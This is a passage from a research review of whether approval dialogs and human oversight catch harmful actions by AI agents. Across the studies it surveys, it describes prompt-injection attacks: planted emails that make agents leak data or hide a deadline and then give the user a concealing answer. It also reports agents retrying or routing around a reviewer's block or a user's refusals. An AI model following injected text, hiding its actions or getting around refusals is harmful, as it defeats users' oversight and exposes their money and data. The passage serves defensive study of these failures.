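OpenAI tested whether agents accept a refusal, using workplace tasks that began just after an automatic reviewer had blocked an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was instead a warning from the software they were using, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent.

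No user refused an action in these tests, and a model may be more likely to stop after a user's refusal than after an error message. But the tests don't appear to have included an attacker. In the invoice errand, the planted email would normally still be in the model's input after the user clicked "Deny", and could keep leading the agent to try another route. If every new attempt raised a dialog and the user had a 90 percent chance of refusing each one, independently of the others, they would refuse all five of five attempts only 59 percent of the time. The risk is higher if one of the attempts uses a tool that doesn't require approval.

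### Attacks designed to stay hidden

People who don't watch an agent work may judge it by its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios, each with a harmless task and a place where the attacker could plant text. To win, an attack generally had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and then give the user an answer that didn't reveal it. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the answer. Seven scenarios used only the check on the action, so concealment didn't count in them.

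The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded:

| Setting | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Tool use, such as email, shopping or home automation | 4.82% |
| Computer use through a screen, mouse and keyboard | 3.13% |
| Coding | 2.51% |

Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When an attack made Opus 4.5 carry out the harmful action, the final answer also met the judge's criteria about 24 percent of the time, compared with about 53 percent for Gemini. An honest final answer would often have given the user a clue, but only after the harm was done.

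These rates don't predict how often real users will suffer an attack. The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. But the participants showed that an attack can often be hidden from the user, and one of the study's scenarios involves a harm that a confirmation dialog might never catch.

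In that scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a pleasant summary and misses the deadline. Few products would ask before marking an email as read, and leaving something out of a summary isn't a tool call. OpenAI also notes that an injection may simply lead the agent to give the user a wrong answer. In the invoice errand, the wrong answer could be the attacker's account number instead of the plumber's.

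An agent can also leak private data while reading. If the user lets it read without asking, the product will treat a query that carries the data out as an ordinary search. P(asks) for these leaks is then close to zero by design, however well the agent scores on payments and emails.

Asking before every search and page load would catch some of these leaks, but it would not prevent a slanted summary. It would also produce many dialogs. OpenAI argues against overly strict lists of trusted sites on the grounds that frequent false alarms "can train people to click through prompts without thinking".

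## Usage records and interviews on consent fatigue

People who click through prompts without thinking are partly showing habituation, the psychological term for a weaker response to something that keeps recurring. When this happens with approval requests, the decline in attention is called consent fatigue. Writers on AI agents also call it approval fatigue.

Part of this decline is automatic. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) connect it to repetition suppression, in which the brain responds less to a stimulus each time it recurs. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people security warnings in a brain scanner for *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, and activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure. People may therefore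 stop looking closely at a dialog before they have made any decision about it.

After fifty harmless requests in a row, a user also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and allowing it is the quickest way back to the task. An agent's dialogs usually share a layout, so a dangerous request can look familiar even if the user has never seen that action before.

Brain-scanning experiments are usually small, and their conditions differ from ordinary phone use. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) also reports a three-week field experiment, in which people became substantially less likely to heed permission warnings. The decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports a 20 percent benefit. Changing a dialog's appearance can get someone to notice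 it, but doesn't help them recognize an attacker's web address.

### Browser warnings in 2013

The largest record of how people respond to security warnings in everyday use is more than a decade old. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from Chrome and Firefox to count what happened after 25.4 million warnings in mid-2013. The warnings filled the page when a site appeared to spread malicious software, imitate another site to steal passwords, or have a faulty certificate, the file that proves a site's identity. Users could leave or click through to the site:

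| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded five of the six warnings most of the time. Earlier laboratory studies had found higher click-through rates, of 55 to 80 percent for similar certificate warnings in Firefox. In one of those studies, more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue.

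These rates are only meaningful alongside the share of warnings that were correct. Nearly every malware and phishing warning was correct, so almost everyone who clicked through took a real risk. Certificate warnings often appeared because a legitimate site was badly configured, so clicking through could be sensible. An agent's confirmation dialogs are more like the certificate warnings, because the user wants most of the actions that need confirmation.

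Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. The most common certificate error in Chrome was an issuer that the browser didn't recognize. Users clicked through 81.8 percent of these warnings, compared with 57.4 percent of those about expired certificates. About half of the clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. Some users may have learned from experience that the common error was usually harmless, which would produce the same pattern as fatigue.

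The comparison between browsers gives some idea of which features help:

- Chrome stated the specific problem in the main text of its certificate warning, and users' responses varied with the problem. Firefox left it for a second dialog, where the type of error made little difference.
- Extra clicks didn't seem to deter people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to pass and Firefox's took one, yet people passed Chrome's more often.
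- Hardly anyone looked for more information. Users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings.

An agent's dialog that puts the destination address behind a "Details" link would therefore probably hide it from nearly everyone.

### Phone permissions and cookie banners

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and users had to accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, reports a survey of 308 users, of whom 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install an app. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten had never noticed that the list existed. Three of the ten who knew but didn't look said they used to read the list but had stopped. About 90 percent of apps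 displayed such a list, so people saw one almost every time they installed an app.

Most of them would not have fully understood the list even if they had read it. Eight of 302 people correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allow. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and the number of people who thought it let the app charge their credit card was almost as high as the number who knew what it did.

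Other people's reviews worked better than the official list. Of the 25 people in the laboratory study, 22 read reviews while choosing an app, and six had at some time used reviews to find out what a permission meant or why an app requested it. Reviews could help people choose connectors in the same way. However, a connector can change after it is reviewed, and attackers can fake reviews, as they faked ratings in the ClawHavoc campaign.

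Cookie banners are probably the consent requests that Europeans see most often. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested different banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More people accepted tracking when the banner offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) found in an experiment with 40 people that removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

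Both studies show that the layout of a request affects the answer even when people's views on tracking stay the same, though neither measured how attention fades over months. When "Always allow" sits next to "Allow once", a click on it may reflect the layout as well as the user's preference.

### What Claude Code users approve

The most detailed public records on agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default before doing either. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent and took it as a sign that many users were approving by reflex.

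The approval rate can't establish this by itself. Suppose two users each see 1,000 requests, 30 of which they ought to refuse. One reads every request and always decides correctly. The other reads nothing and clicks "Deny" at random 3 percent of the time:

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Good requests allowed | 970 of 970 | 941 of 970 |
| Bad requests allowed | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
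| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Careless approvals can't be told apart from justified ones without knowing which requests were bad, so the rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 percent doesn't prove that users became less careful. Newer models may have proposed fewer unwanted commands. A direct test has to include requests known to be dangerous, as Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers did.

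Anthropic's other figures add information because they measure different behavior:

| What Anthropic counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected plans | 39% | Plans that Claude presented for approval |
| Wrote a rule allowing some shell commands without asking | 49.5% | Active command-line users, as of June 2026 |
| Had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Users |
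| Started with prompts off | 25% | Interactive sessions |

The 39 percent shows that Claude Code users do not approve everything they are shown. A plan describes the work in terms of what the user asked for, it appears before the work starts, and rejecting it can lead to a better result, whereas a permission request may be a single line of code in the middle of a task. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice an attack.

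The rules show that many users would rather not be asked at all. Some rules allow far more than they seem to. For example, a user who always allows Python, a common programming language, has allowed any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing every command. It puts the share of users with such rules at 43 percent, and says another 5 percent allow every command outright. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, but if they cover only users who wrote rules, about half did.

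Standing permissions also distort the approval rate, because actions that run without a prompt don't count toward it. Akhawe and Felt describe the same problem with Firefox, which by default remembered a user's decision to trust a faulty site. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site but continues to another on nine visits. In Firefox they see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50 percent. In Chrome, which asked every time, they see ten and click through nine, a rate of 90 percent. Similarly, a Claude Code user who has allowed most commands in advance may refuse a fair share of the remaining requests, even though nearly all of the agent's actions run without a prompt.

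People seem less inclined to approve each step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn runs from the user's message until Claude stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise the agent and don't necessarily supervise it less.

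This is plausible for ordinary mistakes. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Interrupting is less reassuring as a protection against injected actions, because half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and submitting a form takes only a moment. A user who relies on it may see a theft only after it has happened.

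Incident reports suggest that approvals fail in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. One request was to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can execute any code the file contains. These reports can't show how much riskier automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions without approval prompts went well.

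Users also have few alternatives to constant prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only an automatic reviewer that users may have little or no control over. Users tired of clicking may then turn approvals off, even if they would have accepted a few well-chosen limits.

### When clicking quickly makes sense

Users who approve an agent's requests without reading them may be making a reasonable choice. In 2009, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that people often ignore security advice because following it would take more time than they would lose to the attacks. The same can be true of reading an agent's requests.

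Suppose one in 10,000 requests is harmful, and approving a harmful one costs the user $200 on average. The expected loss from approving a request unread is then 2 cents. Reading it carefully takes ten seconds, which costs about 5.6 cents if the user values their time at $20 an hour. Even if careful reading caught every harmful request, it would cost more than it saved.

This user would meet a harmful request about once every 500 days, so in most months clicking quickly would seem fine. But if a million people did the same, they would approve 2,000 harmful requests and lose $400,000 each day. The problem would be hard to see in approval rates, because a user who caught the one harmful request in 10,000 would still approve 99.99 percent of requests instead of 100 percent.

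The calculation also changes with what the user has connected. If the agent can reach $20,000 in savings and a harmful action could take all of it, the expected loss per request is $2, which easily justifies ten seconds of reading. The dialogs may look the same as before, and a habit of approving them unread, formed while sorting recipes, can easily carry over to requests involving the savings account.

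The share of harmful requests also rises if attackers learn that people approve requests without reading them, because attacks become more profitable. If a harmful request causes a $200 loss, reading requests becomes worthwhile once about one in 3,600 is harmful.

Removing harmless requests has a similar effect without any increase in attacks. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Code showed 84 percent fewer permission requests when it could run commands freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access. If the same reduction in the example removed only harmless requests, one in 1,600 of the rest would be harmful, and the expected loss per request would rise to 12.5 cents, more than the cost of reading it. The user would also have only about three requests a day to read, which should slow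 habituation.

Telling everyone to read more carefully would therefore be poor advice for many of the requests people now get. The extra reading would take more time than the protection is worth to them, and they would probably stop doing it.

### What programmers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people directly how they handle these requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, most of whom used Claude Code, and then surveyed 115 others. The permission questions went to 107 of the survey respondents:

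| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Refuse blanket permission and want to be asked each time | 22.4% |

The interviews explain some of these answers. One person worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. A third, with a deadline in three hours, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and that a product shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user wants the same decision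 made automatically.

Users probably pay less attention than the survey suggests. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, and Salerno and colleagues think the share who became less careful is likely higher than the one third who admitted it. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media, which may have attracted people with strong views about agents. The answers show how people decide more reliably than they show how often people read.

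Most respondents seem to use sensible shortcuts. Besides looking harder at changes and deletions, 63.6 percent pay more attention when a request is unexpected, and 67.3 percent are less likely to grant one that doesn't fit the task. With these habits, users should catch many of an agent's own mistakes, such as deleting a folder unrelated to the task.

Checking whether a request is read-only and whether it seems relevant to the task works less well against an attacker. 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access, even though it can let planted text in and private data out. An attacker can also word an injection so that the agent's requests fit the task. In the plumber errand, the agent would ask to look up account details while handling an invoice, and that request would pass both tests.

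Some users do refuse requests, but they may learn little about what the agent does next. One interviewee turned down several requests while an agent was fixing a program. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals. The new approach may have been acceptable, but the interviewee could not tell whether it respected the limits they had set.

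### People who don't program

Nearly all of this agent data describes people doing software work. A separate Anthropic study of Claude Code covered about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Even the non-programmers in that sample chose a programming tool. No company appears to have published comparable approval rates for agents that handle ordinary people's mail, shopping or browsing, and no interview study of similar depth seems to cover those users.

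Consumers may handle requests differently from programmers, but it is hard to say whether better or worse. Someone who asks an agent to do a few errands a week sees far fewer requests than a programmer does, so their attention should fade more slowly. But they may know less about what a request means, as the Android study found. Years of cookie banners and phone permissions may also have taught them to click whichever button closes the dialog.

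Technical skill doesn't guarantee caution either. In the 2013 browser data, Firefox users on Linux, which is popular with technically skilled people, clicked through 34.8 percent of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent on Windows. Linux offers no special protection against giving a password to a fake site. The pattern did not hold for Chrome's malware warnings, which Linux users clicked through less often than Windows users did.

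The consequences of a wrong click probably differ more clearly between programmers and consumers. Programmers often keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo many unwanted changes. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its developer interface were irreversible, and nearly half of those agents' tool calls were for software engineering. Its example of an irreversible action, sending an email to a customer, is rare in programming but routine for an agent that manages a mailbox.

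Salerno and colleagues surveyed programmers, and 58.9 percent of the 107 who answered said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. A consumer assistant asks for this access when someone connects a mailbox.

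## Experiments on whether people catch harmful agent actions

Researchers can measure how often people approve harmful requests by planting a harmful action and counting how many people stop it. In most experiments so far, people let through more than half of the planted actions or errors. How well these results apply to users of consumer agents depends on what each experiment measured.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

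Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Each tester worked in a practice environment where permission requests appeared as usual. Partway through the session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

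Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6 percent. With a group this large, chance alone would move the figure by only about two points either way. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The company also reports that the reviewer stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people stopped six that the reviewer had allowed. The other numbers follow from these:

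| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. People refused 15 percent of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5 percent of those it let through (6 of 116). If the two had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some harmful commands were apparently hard for both to recognize, which makes a person a poor backup for this reviewer.

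The testers seem to have paid less attention as they saw more prompts. They refused the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users refuse about 3 percent of all requests in ordinary work. If the testers had similar habits, after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

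Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the command. If it didn't, the late group may contain more people who click quickly, since they get through more prompts. But the late commands were probably no harder to recognize, because the reviewer's success rate stayed the same however long the session had lasted.

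There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. Anthropic sells the reviewer and published them in the announcement that made the reviewer the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous they looked. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Someone in a practice environment may reasonably assume that nothing terrible can happen, and might read more carefully if the agent were handling their family photos or savings.

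The undisguised command, however, probably made the attack easier to catch than a real one, which can look like part of the job, as in the invoice errand. The artificial workspace probably biases the result in the opposite direction, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

Anthropic also doesn't report the false-alarm rate for this test, which is the share of harmless requests that the testers or the reviewer refused. This matters because a useless reviewer that blocked everything would also have caught all 1,053 commands.

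### How often people refuse good requests

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both kinds of mistake. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action:

| | Approved | Refused |
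|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 66 | 54 |
| Legitimate actions | 110 | 10 |

These volunteers caught 45 percent of the unsafe actions and wrongly refused 8 percent of the legitimate ones.

The prompt often left out information that participants needed. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A vendor's note with planted instructions gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, a person would have to know where the file's contents came from and remember the restriction, and the conventional prompt showed neither. Some of the 54 refusals were probably based on guesses or general suspicion.

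Even so, the volunteers refused unsafe actions more than three times as often as Anthropic's testers did. Their only task was to approve or deny requests, and on average half the requests were unsafe. They took a median of 16 seconds over each decision. People who expect trouble can evidently stay fairly suspicious for a 20-minute session.

If one in 10,000 requests is harmful, as assumed earlier, someone with these volunteers' habits would refuse about 830 good requests for each harmful one they met, and would still approve the harmful one more often than not. In daily life, most people would probably become less strict after a few dozen pointless refusals, and would then miss more attacks.

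### Noticing that an agent has turned against its user

An injected action may never raise a dialog, and then the user can catch it only by noticing that something is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how often people notice. They had 303 people, recruited online, each complete three tasks on HAT-Lab, a platform that imitates ordinary work with AI agents. The researchers had compromised every agent. In one of the nine scenarios, hidden text in a resume skewed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a malicious email led the agent to send out private information and then delete the evidence. In a third, an AI travel agent inflated one price to push customers toward a preferred vendor.

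Each participant saw one of three warnings. One was a disclaimer at the start, which only 24 percent remembered seeing. Another was a small reminder beside every answer. The strongest was an alert that interrupted the work after a suspicious answer and stayed until the participant acknowledged it. At the end, the researchers asked whether the participant had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing:

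| Warning | Noticed something | Group size in the text | Group size in the results tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 101 | 183 |
| Reminder beside each answer | 20.0% | 103 | 60 |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 99 | 60 |

The paper's text and tables give different group sizes, though both add up to 303. The published percentages fit the tables better. Li and colleagues report an overall rate of 14.1 percent, which matches the tables' groups of 183, 60 and 60, whereas the sizes in the text would give 17.8 percent. But the text also describes random assignment to balanced groups, which would almost never produce sizes that uneven if each group was equally likely. The groups may therefore have differed in more than the warning they saw, so the rise from 8.6 to 25 percent is weaker evidence for alerts than it looks.

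The percentages appear to count tasks rather than people, since the 8.6 percent corresponds to 47 of 549 tasks. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28 percent) noticed something at least once. Far fewer could explain what had happened. The paper's headline figure of 2.7 percent correctly identifying the attack seems to cover only the group with the disclaimer. With the alert, the figure was 17.2 percent.

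These numbers come from a survey that participants answered after finishing their tasks, so they aren't refusal rates. Nobody measured whether participants would have clicked "Deny" on a request to send the private information. Someone might refuse such a request without suspecting an attack, or notice the attack only after the message had been sent. Counting "unsure" as noticing is also generous. Since every task contained an attack, the study can't show how often people would have given the same answers without one.

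The alert helped least in the scenarios that most resemble a consumer's errands. It raised the share of participants who noticed the attack from 9.3 to 15 percent for the mail agent and from 7.9 to 15 percent for the travel agent, but from 9.8 to 50 percent for web search. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, since a person can check a search result quickly but needs longer to check whether an email is authentic or an itinerary fairly priced. The reminders and alerts also reassured many participants who had missed the attack, and one said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

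Li and colleagues also describe an "expert's paradox", in which technical specialists are more vulnerable than other people. Specialists did notice less often under every warning:

| Warning | IT specialists | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each answer | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The paper gives no significance test for these differences. The percentages correspond to specialists noticing something in 44 of 357 tasks and the others in 84 of 552. Even if every task counted as independent evidence, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The claim that expertise makes people more vulnerable therefore isn't well supported, but there is also no sign that expertise protected them. People with a master's degree or doctorate were also less likely to notice something than people with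 less education (4.6 percent against 10.7 percent), and this difference is harder to attribute to chance. Participants who were confident of spotting problems with AI did no better than those who weren't.

### Checking the wrong thing

People who check an agent's work can still miss what is wrong with it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed 36 Python programmers through six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and contained a silent defect in two, which broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. The researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functions.

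The team recorded what people did about the silent defects in 71 tasks:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a specific risk in the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28 of 71 (39 percent). Hardly anyone skipped checking. The most common reason a defect went unfixed was that the participant's checks could not have exposed it, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

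One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The code would still pass a test with a cancelled charge, which would wrongly suggest that it worked. Testing a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. To choose that test, a person has to think about how the code might be wrong. Similarly, a user in the invoice errand who confirms the plumber's due date has checked the agent's answer but learned nothing about the theft.

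Participants rarely realized that their checks had been inadequate. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed. In the second half, participants fixed 51 percent of the silent defects, up from 28 percent. They checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

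Skill seemed to help in this study, unlike in HAT-Lab. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. The results probably differ because these defects were in code, which good programmers know how to test, whereas HAT-Lab's attacks were on the agent that produced the answer. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference in the programming study. If that holds more widely, people will not get better at catching mistakes just by using agents more.

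A visible failure made people more alert, but a single success afterwards may have been enough to lower their guard again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the difference may not hold up.

These defects were ordinary errors that no attacker had tried to hide. The participants were also reviewing finished work with no time limit, which differs from answering a dialog in the middle of a task. Everyday errands show a similar pattern, however. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web agent that displayed each of its steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save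 with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most people managed to order a pizza, but one ended up with garlic puffs and fries in the order. The agent had logged adding three items, and the participant believed the log, although only two were in the cart.

Relying on the agent's own account is even riskier when an injection also shapes that account, as many successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition did.

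### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They studied dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that allows data sharing. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern and one task. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it at work. Participants could pause the recording, let it continue, which signaled approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent.

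Across the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72 percent of the time when working alone and 85 percent when supervising. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows 10 improvements, four ties and two declines. Each figure in the table comes from about 11 people, so one person can change it by roughly nine points.

Much of this success probably belongs to the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the patterns by itself. On the remaining five it stopped and asked for confirmation, and these were the five on which supervisors did worst:

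| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervisors avoided these five patterns 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 91 to 100 percent for each of the other 11. The recordings may not have matched Operator's earlier runs exactly, but people seem to have added least where the agent needed a decision from them. Supervisors still did better than people working alone, who avoided these five patterns 33 percent of the time.

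Participants often protected themselves without recognizing the manipulation. They stopped the agent because it had done something they didn't expect, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. But supervising also narrowed people's attention to what the agent was doing. They reported noticing manipulative designs slightly less often than when they worked alone, and one said of the agent's choice of product, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent had done something.

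A person supervising a less careful agent would have more mistakes to catch. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested six agents and a group of people on 600 websites with dark patterns. The people, who had no agent, fell for 31 percent of the dark patterns, while the agents fell for 60 to 79 percent. Operator wasn't among the agents tested, and the websites were different, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but they suggest that results from supervising one agent may not carry over to another.

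Dark patterns also differ from prompt injections in that an attentive supervisor can see them on the page, whereas an injection may be in an email that the user never opens.

Tang and colleagues used recordings, but *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The supervision method affected how often the agent did something problematic more reliably than it affected whether people corrected the problem. Agents that worked from a plan caused fewer problems, but their supervisors were not correspondingly better at stepping in when a problem appeared. Interviews suggested that people intervened when a risky moment seemed to require their judgment.

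### Putting the results into the formula

Published figures can stand in for the four probabilities that multiply to give the chance that a dialog stops an injected action:

- Asks: 0.93, the share of general actions needing approval for which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stopped to ask.
- Shows: 0.89, the share of violations detected by the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built. It feeds an experimental dialog, which can't display a violation that the monitor misses.
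- Refuses: 0.136, from Anthropic's testers, or 0.17 early in a session and 0.05 after 50 prompts.
- Holds: 0.95, because Sol tried to get around an automatic reviewer's block in 5 percent of runs.

Multiplying them gives:

| Who answers the dialog | Refuses | Injected actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 13% |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 11% |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 4% |
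| Someone who refuses every harmful request they can recognize | 100% | 79% |

The calculation is slightly different for the volunteers who saw Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt. That prompt often left out the important facts, so the 45 percent figure for these volunteers already reflects both what the dialog showed and whether they refused. Multiplying it by the figures for asking and holding gives 40 percent.

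With these inputs, the user's decision matters far more than anything else. If the agent asked every time instead of 93 percent of the time, the average tester's result would rise only from 10.7 to 11.5 percent. A company could therefore perfect how often its agent asks, which is the part it finds easiest to measure, and hardly improve users' protection.

But 11 percent is not an estimate of how well dialogs protect real users. The four numbers come from different agents, tasks and people. The figure for asking doesn't appear to come from tests with an attacker. The monitor is a research prototype, so an ordinary consumer dialog may show the important facts much less often. The testers were doing software work in a practice environment and faced an undisguised command. A consumer with savings at stake might be more careful, but would probably also face a better disguised request.

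Multiplying separate averages can also give the wrong answer when the rates are correlated across attacks. Suppose half of all attacks order gift cards. The agent always asks the user before ordering, and users refuse 40 percent of the time. The other half leak data through web searches, which the agent never asks about, and users would refuse only 10 percent of these if it did. The dialogs then stop 20 percent of all attacks. A laboratory study that showed people both kinds equally often would measure a refusal rate of 25 percent, and multiplying this by the 50 percent of attacks the agent asks about would give 12.5 percent. To get the right answer, researchers would have to follow the same attacks from the planted text to the user's click, with people using an agent connected to accounts they care about. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

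## Trials of better ways to ask for approval

People may approve harmful actions because dialogs leave out important facts, appear too often or offer poor choices. If so, a better design should reduce the number they approve, but if the problem is asking people at all, redesign will achieve little. Several recent trials changed how an agent asks for approval and left the decision with the user. For each trial, it matters whether it included injected actions, whether users approved fewer harmful actions, how much extra time they spent, how many more legitimate actions they refused, and whether the effect lasted for weeks.

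### Showing what an action completes

Hossain and colleagues tested four interfaces, each with a separate group of 20 people. The first was the conventional prompt. The second added the exact inputs of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of the action.

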